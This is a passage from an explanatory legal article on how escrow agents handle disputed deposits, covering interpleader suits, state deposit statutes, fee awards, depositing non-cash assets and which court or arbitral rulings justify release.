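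Virtanen argued that O'Connell had to return the certificates as soon as Virtanen asked for them, and the court did not decide whether that was true. Keeping them might therefore have carried some risk. Interpleader would have been much less risky, because O'Connell could have given the certificates to the court and asked it to release him from further liability.

### Where the hold-or-interplead rule comes from

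*Virtanen* takes its rule from *Diaz v. United California Bank* (1977), which it cites to support a duty to hold or interplead. *Silverlake* relies on *Diaz* mainly for a duty to ask questions. The *Diaz* opinion, available on FindLaw, is more cautious than either.

Edelso Diaz, a recent immigrant who could not read or write English, sold the assets of his restaurant for $19,000. The buyer opened an escrow at a bank, and the instructions, on the bank's printed forms, called for the buyer to sign a promissory note for $7,000. A later instruction reduced the note to $5,100 to cover repairs. Before the escrow closed, a lawyer for Diaz and his wife sent the bank the sale agreement and a letter claiming that the $7,000 was a mistake and that the note should have been for $19,000. The bank ignored the letter and closed the escrow.

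The court agreed with the bank that the sellers could not change joint instructions by themselves, so the bank had no duty to replace $7,000 with $19,000. Closing on the original terms might not have broken the escrow agreement. But the letter had warned the bank of a possible mistake about something important, and closing "blindly" after such a warning could be negligent.

The bank's own form gave it an "absolute right" to stop or to file an interpleader suit if it received conflicting demands or notices. The bank argued that this right did not oblige it to stop. The court read the clause against the bank, which had written it, and treated the lawyer's letter as a conflicting demand even though the buyer had sent nothing to oppose it. It concluded that the bank had to at least delay the closing until somebody cleared up the confusion.

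This applied whether or not the sellers were right, because the bank needed only to notice that the papers didn't match and ask about it. The lawyer's figure of $19,000 looks doubtful too. The sellers' agreement provided for $7,000 immediately and 40 payments of $300, which suggests that a note for the unpaid balance would have been for $12,000.

*Diaz* also reached the appeal court without a trial. The bank had filed a demurrer, an objection that a claim would fail even if all the alleged facts were true, and the trial court had accepted it and dismissed the claims against the bank. The appeal court decided only that those claims could go ahead and expressed no view on whether the bank had been negligent. *Virtanen* made the rule firmer. The court applied the choice between holding and interpleading to an escrow that rested on a cover letter rather than a bank's form, and it upheld a jury's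 verdict. *Virtanen* is therefore the better California authority for the rule, although O'Connell had conceded much of it.

The wording of the clause may explain why the bank in *Diaz* lost its appeal while the escrow company in *Yamaguchi* won. The bank's form listed a contrary notice as a reason to stop. The Hawai'i agreement in *Yamaguchi* protected the company if it followed the terms despite a contrary notice from either side. Parties who want the agent to ignore protests can write that into the agreement, but *Diaz* suggests that a court will be wary of such a clause in a printed form signed by people who can't read it.

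### When the signatures match but the deal does not

In *Silverlake*, the authorized representatives of both the buyer and the seller signed every release, but Stewart Title was still liable. The money came from the Dromys, a California family with a real estate business. They thought they were buying half of the 17 hotels, and they trusted Oren, a friend of almost 50 years, to handle the deal. Between February and April 2015, they wired more than $13 million into the escrow without contacting Hale.

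Hale's instructions came from the purchase contract, which allowed her to release only the $400,000 deposit before the county recorded the deeds. In March, Oren and the managers of the buyer and the seller secretly replaced the hotel purchase with a sale of shares in the companies that owned the hotels. They never gave Hale the new contract, but they sent her signed instructions to pay out the money as it arrived, much of it to companies that Oren controlled.

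Hale, who had more than 50 years of experience, received documents in March showing that the buyer would end up with 12.5% of the hotels instead of all of them. The documents also named new owners, including the Dromys' company. On April 13 she told a colleague that the deal was "pretty strange if you ask me". Three days later, she released another $3.2 million. By April 22 she had paid out everything, and she admitted at trial that she knew by then that no closing was possible.

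The Dromys' expert thought that escrow officers needed written permission from anyone who sent them money, while Stewart Title's expert thought that they should simply follow instructions. The judge found both views too extreme and combined parts of each into escalating duties. An officer with a well-founded suspicion of fraud should pause, perhaps for only minutes or hours. If the instructions are unclear or conflict with earlier ones, the officer should ask questions. If the answers show that several people have a claim to the money, the officer should interplead it.

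Hale did none of this, and the judge held that Stewart Title had been negligent. The company owed the Dromys no fiduciary duty, because they were not parties to the escrow and had given it no instructions. The judge also found the Dromys equally at fault for sending $13 million without reading the contract or calling the escrow company, so they could recover at most half of their loss. They claimed $12.86 million after what they had already recovered, which limited them to about $6.4 million before interest. Stewart Title was still disputing part of the total.

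How far other courts will follow *Silverlake* is uncertain. It is one federal trial judge's application of California law, and it fits poorly with *Lee*, in which a California court found no duty to disclose even a known fraud. The judge tried to avoid the problem by limiting the officer's questions to who could give instructions and what those instructions were, rather than whether the deal was honest. In practice, an officer who asks who the new owners are is to some degree asking about both. The ruling is most convincing on the mismatch between the release instructions and the purchase contract, which Hale could see from the documents without suspecting anyone.

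The ruling affects what counts as an end to the dispute for the title company holding the $20,000. A joint instruction normally ends it. But if the instruction comes from people who were not in the original deal, or calls for paying somebody the contract never mentions, the company should ask why before it pays.

### How long the agent can hold the stake

The North Carolina opinion sets no time limit, so the lawyer could hold the $2,000 for years. Some states have decided this is too long, at least for house deposits.

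Florida law sets out what a real estate broker holding a deposit must do after receiving conflicting demands for it, or when the broker has a good-faith doubt about who should get it. Under section 475.25 of the Florida Statutes (2025 version, reprinted in The Fund's *One Contract Two Perspectives*), the broker must promptly notify the state's real estate commission and choose one of four procedures. The broker can ask the commission to decide who gets the money, go to court, or, if all the parties consent, send the dispute to arbitration or mediation. If mediation doesn't succeed within 90 days of the last demand, the broker must promptly use one of the other procedures.

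The Florida Administrative Code's *Section 61J2-10.032* sets deadlines for acting "promptly." The broker must notify the commission within 15 business days of the last demand and start one of the procedures within 30 business days of it. If a Florida broker held the $20,000 and received the second demand on Monday, July 12, 2027, the broker would have to notify the commission by August 2 and start a procedure by August 23.

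The same rule covers a party who doesn't answer. If the seller claims the deposit and the buyer ignores the broker's inquiry, the broker can send the buyer a formal notice and may pay the seller if the buyer does not respond within seven business days. This works much like the objection window in a New York house contract, except that it applies even if the parties' contract doesn't include one.

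A broker who breaks these rules risks a fine of up to $5,000 for each offense and can lose their license. A broker who promptly uses a procedure and follows the result is safe from a disciplinary complaint about the deposit, but the statute doesn't guarantee protection from a lawsuit by the buyer or seller. Maxson (2026), a lawyer for the trade association Florida Realtors, describes the form brokers use to report a dispute and notes that a broker who isn't holding the money doesn't need to file it.

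Florida also lets the broker make some decisions. If a buyer tried in good faith to meet the contract's financing terms and failed, the broker may return the deposit without notifying anyone. The broker judges whether the buyer really tried. This is convenient when the answer is obvious, but a cautious broker facing an angry seller would probably report the dispute anyway.

California law penalizes a buyer or seller who unjustifiably refuses to sign. Under section 1057.3 of the California Civil Code (1990), if a home sale doesn't close on time, either side can make a written demand for the return of the deposit. The other then has 30 days to sign whatever the escrow agent needs to release it. A party who refuses without a good-faith reason owes the depositor the deposit itself, damages of three times that amount up to a maximum of $1,000, and legal fees. A seller who blocked the return of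 the $20,000 without such a reason would owe the $20,000, another $1,000 and the buyer's legal fees, which could easily exceed the $1,000.

The buyer would first have to prove there was no good-faith dispute, meaning the seller had no reasonable basis for thinking he could keep the money. In the argument over day 14 and day 15, the seller would almost certainly have such a basis. The statute therefore deters refusals made only out of spite or to gain bargaining power, but does little about ordinary disagreements. It covers only properties with one to four homes, one of which the buyer plans to live in. It doesn't penalize the escrow agent. When someone sues under the statute, the agent pays the disputed money into court, minus its charges, and has no further responsibility for it.

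An agent not covered by such a statute should set its own deadline. Thirty days from the second demand is a reasonable starting point, given the periods in Florida and California. The agent should state the deadline in its first letter so that both sides know how long they have to negotiate. It should choose a shorter period if the stake could lose value quickly, as Virtanen's shares did. If the stake is only $2,000, the threat of court is less convincing, since a lawsuit could cost more than that.

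## Taking the dispute to court

If the deadline in its first letter passes without a joint instruction, the title company holding the $20,000 can interplead the money by suing the buyer and the seller together. The company accuses neither of them of wrongdoing, and it can usually leave the case early while they continue to argue about day 14 and day 15.

A bank in Indiana recently did the same with much more at stake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, had won a judgment of about $157 million against the lender CashCall and its owner, J. Paul Reddam, who put up an account at the bank as security while they appealed. Merchants Bank of Indiana's *Complaint-in-Interpleader and for Declaratory Relief* (2026) describes what happened after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. On June 11, 2026, the CFPB told the bank to hand over the account, which held about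 $144 million. The same day, lawyers for CashCall and Reddam told the bank not to, because they were going to ask the trial court to cancel the judgment. The bank wrote to both sides the next day that it would wait for a joint instruction or a court order. The CFPB threatened "all appropriate actions" against the bank, and CashCall and Reddam warned that the bank might owe them the value of the account. On July 2, the bank sued them all.

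The bank's contract required it to follow the CFPB's instructions "without further consent" from anyone, but another clause let it interplead, or do nothing, if it was in good-faith doubt about what to do. The CFPB argued that this clause did not apply, because asking a court to cancel a judgment does not make it less final. Its argument was strong because an appeals court had already affirmed the judgment, according to the CFPB's *CashCall, Inc., WS Funding, and Delbert Services*. Suing still made sense for the bank, since paying the wrong side could have cost it $144 million, far more than waiting for a judge would. The delay was riskier for the claimants. Law360's *Subprime Lender CashCall Hits Ch. 11 With Over $400M In Debt* reported that CashCall filed for bankruptcy in July with more than $400 million in judgments against it.

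### From rival claims to discharge

The agent first has to show that at least two people have competing claims to the same stake, which is easy to do. In one California case, a law firm held original recordings of the singer Nina Simone that it had received while representing Andrew Stroud. Stroud's estate wanted them back, and Simone's estate was among the other claimants. Judge White (2014), in *Methven & Associates Professional Corporation v. Paradies-Stroud et al*, required the firm only to believe in good faith that there were or might be "colorable" rival claims, meaning claims with some plausible basis. The firm did not have to work out who would win. So the title company can interplead even if it thinks the seller counted the days correctly.

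The agent then gives up the stake, normally by depositing it in the court's registry, an account that the clerk runs. Sometimes it can instead post a bond guaranteeing that the value will be there when the court orders delivery. Either way, the property is safe while the claimants argue. This protection was missing in *Virtanen*.

Next the judge discharges the agent. This ends the agent's liability for the stake, and the judge often forbids the claimants to sue the agent over the stake anywhere else. The claimants then litigate against each other, with evidence and, if necessary, a trial. They can still demand documents and testimony from the agent, so it should keep its file.

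Judges treat everything up to the discharge as the first stage and the dispute between the claimants as the second. Hellerstein (2025) kept these stages separate in *Regisford v. Lockamy*. Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which collects royalties for songwriters, was holding more than $145,000 from songs that two people claimed to own. One of them proposed that BMI pay her half the money immediately and deposit the rest. Judge Hellerstein refused because the whole amount was in dispute, and he would not consider who had the better claim until the money was in court.

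### The two federal routes

American federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases. Section 1335 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, headed *Interpleader*, lets them hear an agent's suit if the stake is worth at least $500 and at least two of the rival claimants are citizens of different states. The agent's own citizenship doesn't matter, and other claimants may share a state. Section 1397 of the same title lets the agent sue wherever any one of the claimants lives. Under section 2361 (1999), the court can serve papers on claimants anywhere in the country and order them not to sue over the stake in any other state or federal court.

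The other route is Rule 22 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It allows interpleader in cases that a federal court could hear anyway, because they involve federal law or because the agent and the claimants come from different states and the stake is large enough. Merchants Bank used Rule 22 because its dispute concerned a federal judgment, and BMI used it because copyright is federal law.

| | Sections 1335, 1397 and 2361 | Rule 22 |
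|---|---|---|
| Smallest stake | $500 | Over $75,000, unless the case involves federal law |
| Citizenship | Two rival claimants from different states | Agent from a different state than every claimant, unless the case involves federal law |
| Deposit or bond | Required | Optional |
| Where to sue | Any district where a claimant lives | Ordinary rules |
| Serving papers | Nationwide | Ordinary limits |
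| Order against other lawsuits | The statute authorizes it | Possible but not automatic |

If the buyer, the seller and the title company are all Californian, the company can't use either the statute or Rule 22 and has to go to a state court. If the buyer has since moved permanently to Nevada, the company can use the statute, even though $20,000 is far too little for Rule 22.

Agents still file these suits in federal courts that can't hear them. The law firm Bressler (2026), which represents insurers in many of these suits, reviewed rulings from the second quarter of 2026. A Texas federal court dismissed a case because the claimants from different states were not opposing each other, but it let the agents try again. An Illinois court dismissed one brought by the broker Charles Schwab because a claimant was an American living abroad, who counts as a citizen of no state for this purpose. A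 Missouri court held that it could not hear a Rule 22 case if all the claimants came from the same state, even if the agent came from a different one. Bressler calls this ruling an outlier, but an agent in front of that judge would need another court. The problem can be more serious when a claimant is itself a state, because the court may have no power over it.

A court with jurisdiction may also decline to hear the case. In another case in the Bressler review, two brothers had been fighting in New York's state courts for four years over a $6.25 million life insurance payment and more than $40 million in other assets. When the insurer interpleaded in federal court, the judge left the matter to the state courts and sent the money back to the insurer. Bressler, which represented the insurer, thinks the judge mainly wanted to avoid dealing with the brothers. A California federal court also deferred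 to a state case in 2026, but it kept the money in its registry while it waited, which is much better for the agent.

The order against other lawsuits protects little beyond the agent and the stake. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Fire & Cas. Co. v. Tashire* (1967). A bus and a truck collided in California, killing or injuring people from five states and Canada, and four victims sued for more than $1 million. State Farm insured the truck driver for at most $20,000 per accident. It paid that amount into a federal court in Oregon and asked the court to make the victims bring all their claims against State Farm and the driver in that court. The court did so, and later extended its order to claims against the bus company at the company's request.

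The Supreme Court let the interpleader go ahead but limited the trial court's control over the victims to the fund. A dispute over a $20,000 insurance policy did not entitle that court to dictate where dozens of people sued a bus company for far more. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *Travelers Indemnity Company v. Greyhound Lines, Inc.* (1967). The victims there could sue the people they blamed wherever they liked but could not collect from the insurer until all the cases had ended.

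In the house sale, the court can stop the buyer from suing the title company over the $20,000, but it cannot use the deposit as a reason to stop the buyer from suing the seller in another court for lying about the roof.

### State courts, England and Germany

Most disputes over house deposits belong in state court. Section 386 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a person facing rival claims sue the claimants or, if one of them has already sued, bring the others into that case. The agent can deposit the money it admits owing with the court without first asking a judge for permission.

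Trellis' *MP&A In support of LTC's Motion to Discharge & Dismiss Stakeholder* comes from a dispute much like the one over the $20,000. An escrow company held $24,000 and wrote to the claimants more than once asking them to agree on an instruction. Nobody answered its letters of June 27, 2022, and on August 12 it filed an interpleader complaint and deposited the whole amount with the clerk.

In England, Part 86 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* lets a stakeholder (the holder of the disputed property) ask a court to resolve rival claims to debts, money or "goods or chattels" (movable things). The stakeholder can apply when it has received rival claims or expects them. It applies to the court where a claimant has already sued it or, if none has, to a court where a claimant could. It must give a witness statement that it has no interest in the property beyond its charges or costs, is not colluding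 with a claimant, and will hand over the property as the court directs. The judge can then decide who gets the property or order a trial.

A solicitor may have to take such a dispute to court against its own client. In *Stephenson Harwood LLP v Medien Patentverwaltung AG*, a law firm received settlement money for its client in January 2019. A Mr Kagan claimed part of it, so the firm set aside $570,000. He and the client each demanded that sum and threatened to sue, and the firm asked the court for directions.

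German law lets the holder deposit the disputed property without a lawsuit. Under section 372 of the German Civil Code, someone who owes money and cannot tell who the rightful creditor is can deposit it with a public office, normally at the local court. The uncertainty must not result from the debtor's negligence. If the debtor also gives up the right to take the money back, the deposit counts as payment. The office pays out when the claimants agree or when one of them wins a final judgment against the other.

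A deposit releases the holder faster than interpleader does, and the claimants can take as long as they like to sue each other. But no judge has approved the deposit, so the holder may have to defend it later if a disappointed claimant argues that the holder should have known whom to pay. In an American interpleader, the agent deals with that argument before leaving the case.

### When the court will not let the agent go

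A court will refuse a deposit if there is no second claim. In 2025 Bank of America asked to deposit money left over from a lawsuit that had ended and to be released as its custodian. The court refused, according to Counsel Stack's *Aaron v. Atchison Topeka*, because the bank itself acknowledged that the money belonged to one named woman, so there was no dispute to decide. In a ruling on FindLaw, a different court accepted a deposit in a concluded case but later returned it, because working out who should get the money could have meant long proceedings with a new party. That court suggested a separate interpleader suit.

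If the second claim is weak, the agent may get only part of what it wants from the court. Bressler describes a case in North Carolina in which a magistrate judge recommended in May 2026 that the court discharge the insurer MetLife but refuse it legal fees and a permanent order against other lawsuits. The judge doubted the merits of the rival claim, and MetLife had waited four months to sue and had not tried to settle the dispute first. The recommendation is a good reason for an escrow agent to ask for a joint instruction before it goes to court, even if it expects no answer.

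Claimants often argue that the agent caused the conflict. In 2020 somebody calling themselves a "white knight hacker" moved more than 23 million coins of the cryptocurrency Steem into a wallet at the exchange Bittrex and asked Bittrex to return them to their original owners. A group of users claimed about 8.75 million coins. Steemit, the company behind the currency's main website, told Bittrex that the coins were stolen and that it should not release them. When Bittrex interpleaded, the users accused it of manufacturing the dispute by ignoring their requests.

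Judge Dillon rejected this argument in her *Memorandum Opinion* of March 2022. Bittrex had spent the time finding out who the claimants were and what they wanted, and a holder is not liable merely for "not picking a winner". But the argument can succeed on other facts. In *Lee v. West Coast Life* (2012), a federal appeals court held that interpleader does not protect a holder whose own negligence created the conflict. If the title company had negligently drafted the cancellation clause without making clear when the 14 days began, it could still deposit the $20,000, but the buyer might be able to sue it for the drafting.

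The same distinction explains what happens to other claims against the agent. In early 2026, two courts dismissed breach-of-contract claims against holders because the claimants were essentially complaining that the holder had not paid them (Bressler, 2026). One claimant argued that the holder should have investigated the rival claims, but the court found no legal support for this. A claim is more likely to survive if it would exist no matter who owned the stake. For example, if the title company had already sent $3,000 of the deposit to a stranger by mistake, interpleading the other $17,000 would not release it from liability for the lost $3,000.

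An agent that wants part of the stake for itself can still interplead, because Rule 22 allows this even if the holder denies owing anything to some or all of the claimants. But the agent has to stay in the case to argue for its share, so it cannot get the early discharge. Merchants Bank avoided this by claiming only its customary fees and charges.

Delay alone rarely blocks an interpleader suit. The Stroud side complained that the law firm holding the Simone recordings had waited too long, but Judge White ruled that delay could affect costs or discharge without making the suit improper. In a Nevada case from March 2026, a judge found an insurer's delay of several years unreasonable but let its suit proceed because the claimants had not shown that the delay had harmed them.

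### What it costs and how long it takes

Agents usually ask the court to pay their legal fees out of the stake, on the theory that the claimants benefit from having one lawsuit instead of several. The two Bressler reviews include five awards from 2026 that can be compared with the size of the fund:

| Case | Fund | Award | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farmers v. Advanced Surgical Care* | $1,000,000 | $7,315 | 0.7% |
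| *Farmers v. Pearce* | $1,000,000 | $7,500 | 0.8% |
| *Protective Life v. Lankford* | $530,000 | $9,227 | 1.7% |
| *Morgan v. Merrill* | $220,000 | $5,000 | 2.3% |
| *Argonaut v. You Move We Move* | $100,000 | $8,840 | 8.8% |

The fees hardly depend on the size of the fund, so they take a much larger share of a small fund. These figures are probably low for an escrow dispute, because most of the holders were insurers, which file such suits routinely, and nobody opposed three of the requests.

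Courts sometimes refuse to award an agent its legal fees. Judge Hellerstein refused BMI's request because disputes over royalties are an ordinary part of its business, and one claimant had told him that her contract with BMI did not mention legal fees. A court could easily say the same about a title company and disputed deposits, so the company's escrow agreement should state who pays its legal fees. Judge Dillon awarded Bittrex its fees for the successful motion but charged them only to the users who had opposed it. Steemit had not opposed the motion, so it paid none of the fees.

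Suppose the title company interpleads the $20,000 in a California court and spends $5,000 (the lowest award in the table) on a lawyer and $400 on court fees. If the judge lets it recover both amounts from the deposit, $14,600 remains. If the buyer and the seller each spend $4,000 on their own lawyers, the winner is left with $10,600, and the loser gets nothing after spending $4,000. If they had split the deposit at the start, each would have had $10,000.

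A party with a probability *p* of winning can expect $14,600*p* − $4,000 from the lawsuit, which is more than $10,000 only if *p* is above about 96%. California judges can make one claimant pay the agent's costs. If the loser had to pay them here, the winner would keep $16,000 and the loser would be down $9,400, so the break-even probability would fall to about 76%. Few people should be that confident about how to count 14 days. The title company could usefully include these numbers in its last letter before suing.

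The court may also charge for holding the money. The *Standing Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois sets a fee of 0.2% a year on interpleader deposits, deducted from the interest. That would be $40 a year on the house deposit and $288,000 a year on an account the size of the one at Merchants Bank.

Agents get out of these disputes at very different speeds. BMI filed its interpleader complaint on February 4, 2025, and Judge Hellerstein discharged BMI on May 6, 91 days later. Bittrex waited until March 2022, almost two years after the users first asked for their coins, partly because its first attempt at a deposit failed. The insurer US Life, represented by Bressler, was discharged in April 2026 from a suit filed in 2024. One possible claimant in that suit was a pension plan whose only administrator had died, so it needed someone else to act for it. US Life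 recovered $15,000 in fees.

All these times run only to the end of the first stage. The claimants to BMI's royalties had been suing each other since 2023 and still had to finish litigating. Interpleader can end faster if a claimant never answers, because the court can then enter a default judgment against that claimant.

### Depositing something that is not money

Federal Rule 67, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 67*, lets a party deposit money "or some other deliverable thing" with the court if the judge gives permission. Judge White used the rule to accept the Nina Simone recordings, which the law firm had listed in an inventory.

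Court clerks are mostly set up to take money, however. The *Filing Tips* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia require a cashier's or certified check for interpleader deposits. An agent holding anything else should call the clerk before filing, because under the interpleader statute the court has no jurisdiction without a deposit or a bond. The law firm Foley describes a 2014 appeal in which the judges turned an insurer away for lack of "cash on the barrelhead".

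Bittrex first asked to deposit the cryptocurrency itself with the court, which denied the motion. Bittrex then offered a bond for about $3.94 million, the users' estimate of their coins' value, and Judge Dillon accepted it. She also ordered Bittrex to return the coins that only Steemit claimed. In California, however, another exchange's lawyers obtained what Farella Braun + Martel's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Interpleader Action* calls the first known interpleader deposit of cryptocurrency with a federal district court.

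A bond lets the agent keep an asset that would be awkward to move or sell. In May 2026 a federal court in Alabama accepted a $90,000 bond, about 1% of the asset's value, for a brokerage account worth roughly $9 million. The claimants did not want the broker to sell the securities, because the sale would have triggered taxes. Bressler points out that the broker could probably have avoided the deposit question by also suing under Rule 22, which doesn't require a deposit. Merchants Bank sued under that rule and asked to keep holding the $144 million itself, according to the National Law Review's *Who Gets It?* (2026).

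Source code is less suited to deposit with a court than cryptocurrency is. An exchange that transfers a coin to the court no longer has it, but an escrow agent that gives the clerk a drive of source code may still have copies on its own servers and in its backups. To actually give up the stake, the agent would have to erase those copies and swear that it had. The clerk would then be responsible for a trade secret on a drive that could fail, in an office that normally stores checks and paper.

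A bond is not much better for secret code. The parties could agree on an amount for Steem because it had a market price, which unreleased code does not have. If the code leaked, paying its maker would not make it secret again. A customer who needs the code to keep a system running may not want money either.

The most practical course is probably to interplead under Rule 22 or a state procedure and ask the judge to order the agent to keep the code where it is. The agent already has secure storage, and a court order would make unauthorized release punishable as contempt. The judge could still discharge the agent from having to choose between the claimants, but the agent would remain responsible for keeping the code safe, perhaps for years. It should therefore ask for an order that also settles who pays for storage and what happens if the agent goes out of business. If Rule 22 is unavailable,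 the agent can use the statute, but it would then have to persuade the court to accept a bond for code that nobody can price.

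## Deciding which ruling is enough to release on

Once the $20,000 is in a court's registry, the clerk pays it out and the title company has nothing to decide. But an agent is often still holding the money or asset when a court or arbitrator rules. The buyer and seller may have sued each other without involving the company, or gone to arbitration, or the judge may have told the agent to keep an asset that is hard to deposit with the court. Suppose a judge finds that the buyer cancelled on day 14. The buyer sends the company a copy of the judgment and asks for the money, and the seller writes that he will appeal.

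If the company pays the buyer now and the seller wins his appeal, the seller will try to recover the $20,000, which the buyer may have spent. If the company waits, the buyer could be without the money for another year or two, and the company might be disobeying a court. The right choice depends on the kind of ruling, the terms of the escrow agreement and whether the judge ordered the company to do anything.

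### Six rulings, weakest first

| Ruling | Risk if the agent releases | Risk if the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's finding | The loser sues, unless the agreement lists such a finding as a trigger | Breach of contract, if the agreement does list it |
| Interim order | A higher court reverses it after the stake has gone | Contempt, if it orders the agent to act |
| Arbitral award that no court has confirmed | A court sets the award aside | Breach of contract, if the agreement accepts awards |
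| First-instance judgment | The loser appeals and wins | Contempt, if it orders the agent to pay |
| Judgment under appeal | The same, and an appeal is already under way | Contempt, unless a court has paused the judgment |
| Final order | Very little | Contempt or a lawsuit, with hardly any excuse |

The rows rank the rulings roughly by how likely each is to last, not by how strongly it binds the agent. An agent can go to prison for ignoring an interim order, which may last only a few weeks, but not for ignoring an expert's finding.

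An expert might be an accountant who works out how much the buyer of a company still owes the seller. The expert's authority comes from the parties' contract, so if the release clause doesn't mention the expert's finding, the agent should treat it as one party's evidence.

Judges make interim orders before they decide a case, usually to keep things as they are. In a New York case, one party to a reinsurance agreement (insurance for insurers) got an order stopping the other from drawing on a $32 million trust account while they arbitrated, with US Bank as the stakeholder. The court made the party that got the order provide a $1.6 million guarantee, 5% of the account, and a higher court reversed the order in June 2007. A holder risks little by obeying an order like this, because the money is still there if the order is reversed. An interim order to hand the money over is much more dangerous.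 An agent that receives one should immediately tell the other party and ask the judge to require security from the recipient. It can't ignore the order, since a court can punish disobedience even if a higher court later decides the order was wrong.

An arbitral award needs a court's confirmation before the winner can enforce it like a judgment. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the winner has a year to ask for confirmation, and the loser normally has three months to ask a court to set the award aside. The grounds for setting it aside are narrow, such as bribery or an arbitrator deciding something the parties never submitted. An ordinary legal mistake usually isn't enough, though an appeal court can reverse a trial judge for one. The award's low place in the table is therefore a little misleading. An agent with a choice should probably wait until the three months have passed and then pay.

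A trial court's judgment can be enforceable long before it is final. In an American federal court, the winner of a money judgment generally has to wait 30 days before collecting. After that the winner can collect even during an appeal, unless the loser posts security or a judge otherwise pauses ("stays") enforcement. The account at Merchants Bank of Indiana was security of this kind. A winner who collects and then loses the appeal normally has to repay the money.

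The agent could also face a claim if a higher court reverses the ruling it relied on. In a 1998 case before a Florida District Court of Appeal, a lawyer named Greenman argued that lawyers don't have to return money their clients received under a judgment that was later reversed. The court called this argument "entirely correct and quite irrelevant" because the claim against him concerned his duties as an escrow agent. It allowed the claim to go ahead without finding him liable.

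### What counts as a final order

Many escrow agreements avoid these problems by accepting only a final order. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Release of Escrow Clause in Contracts*, from an agreement involving Front Porch Digital, requires a "final and non-appealable" judgment, order, decree or award from a court with jurisdiction. The party presenting the order must also supply an opinion from its lawyer, satisfactory to the agent, that the court had jurisdiction and that nobody can appeal. Eight contracts in the Law Insider database apply the same test to escrowed documents.

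Read literally, the clause doesn't cover an arbitrator's award, because an arbitrator is not a court. The winner would have to get a court to confirm the award and then wait until nobody could appeal the confirmation. The delay might surprise parties who chose arbitration for its speed. BIMCO's shipping form avoids this delay by allowing release on a final award without court confirmation.

Agents ask for a legal opinion because an escrow officer can't easily tell from a judgment whether the time to appeal has run out. In an ordinary federal civil case, the loser has 30 days to appeal and, after losing the appeal, 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If a judge ruled for the buyer on March 1, 2028, the seller would have until March 31 to appeal. If he appealed and lost on March 1, 2029, he would have until May 30, 2029, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Some motions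 in the trial court also restart the 30-day period, and the officer wouldn't learn of them from the judgment.

Even the parties can disagree about whether an order is final. TransPerfect was fighting Pincus, a court-appointed official, over payments secured by an escrow fund. It argued in the Delaware courts that it had effectively abandoned certain claims on appeal, so the order rejecting them had already become final. The judges disagreed, noting that it had brought eight distinct objections. An escrow officer would have had little chance of telling from the appeal papers whether the order was final.

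An opinion shifts this work to a lawyer and gives the agent good evidence that it acted carefully. But the winner has to pay for the opinion, and an agent that wants to delay can keep rejecting it as unsatisfactory. When little is at stake, a court clerk's certificate that the time to appeal has passed would be cheaper. Federal clerks already certify this for winners who want to enforce a judgment in another district.

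The definition should also cover attempts to reopen a judgment that nobody can appeal any longer. CashCall and the CFPB disagreed about this in the Merchants Bank case. A sensible clause would let the agent pay despite a request to reopen, unless a judge has ordered a stay. Otherwise the loser could delay payment by filing one request after another.

Some agents prefer not to wait for finality. Chicago Title's *SYFCREC 2021* (2021), an escrow form, directs the agent to obey any order of any court "with or without jurisdiction". Under the form, the agent isn't liable to anyone if a court later reverses the order. Law Insider's *Common use of Compliance with Court Orders Clause in Contracts* found a slightly more cautious clause in 37 contracts. It covers only orders that the agent's own lawyer advises are binding on the agent.

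If the title company used the Chicago Title form and the judge ordered it to pay the buyer, it could do so immediately. The seller would bear the risk that the buyer couldn't repay the money after a successful appeal. Under a final-order clause, the buyer would have to wait for the appeal to end, even if it was hopeless. But the company would still have to obey a judge who ordered it to pay sooner, so to delay payment it would have to show the judge the clause and ask for a stay.

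### Whether the ruling orders the agent to do anything

A judge can decide who is entitled to the property in escrow without ordering the agent to release it. If the title company holding the $20,000 wasn't part of the lawsuit, and the judge only declared that the money belongs to the buyer, the company isn't in contempt if it keeps holding the money. Whether it has to pay the buyer depends on the release clause in the escrow agreement.

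A party can avoid this gap by asking the court to order its opponent to sign a joint instruction, which the agent can follow without interpreting a judgment. A 2022 brief in the Delaware courts describes a $10 million escrow fund that was stuck because one company, Argon, had made a claim against it. The other company, Rex, asked the court to declare the claim invalid and to make Argon sign a joint instruction releasing the money to Rex.

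If the loser still refuses to sign, Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint someone else to sign, and that signature has the same effect as the loser's own. The release clause could usefully require the agent to accept such a signature.

If an order instead stops a payment, the title company should hold the money as soon as it learns of the order, and work out afterwards whether the order applied to it. A federal injunction binds the parties, and also anyone who knows about it and acts with a party to break it. If a judge forbids the buyer to take the $20,000 and the company pays him after reading the order, the company risks contempt even if the order doesn't name it.

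An agent that believes an order is invalid should ask for a stay or appeal. Michael Wolk's case shows the danger of not paying. In 2016 he agreed to hold the proceeds of a settlement for Alejandro Abeles and others. According to a New York trial court decision, he had not paid out any of the money by January 2017, when he and two others sued Abeles over claims that included unpaid legal fees. The lawsuit ended by agreement that year, but the court later found that the money was owed to Abeles and issued orders in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

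Wolk argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the case or over him. The trial judge refused to cancel the orders and granted Abeles's request for sanctions against Wolk in July 2024. The New York appeal court unanimously affirmed these rulings in *Justicebacker Inc. v Abeles*, because Wolk was still the escrow agent and had the money. His position was especially weak because he had also sued Abeles himself, but an impartial agent would also have had trouble defending such a long delay.

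### Foreign orders and orders that conflict

Suppose the seller lives in Mexico and a Mexican judge orders the California title company to pay him. The order has no direct force in California, so the seller would first have to ask a California court to recognize it. California and many other states have adopted a uniform law on recognizing foreign judgments, but it covers only money judgments that are final and enforceable in the country that issued them. A foreign order to hand over source code falls outside that law. A court might still recognize it on general principles, but the result would be harder to predict.

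Arbitral awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries must enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. Parties from different countries therefore have a good reason to choose arbitration, provided their release clause lets the agent release on an award.

Two courts can also issue opposite orders. The Chicago Title form doesn't help much here, because it directs the agent to obey "any and all" orders, and the agent can't obey both. The form also protects the agent only from claims by the parties and other people, not from contempt, because the parties can't waive a court's power to punish disobedience.

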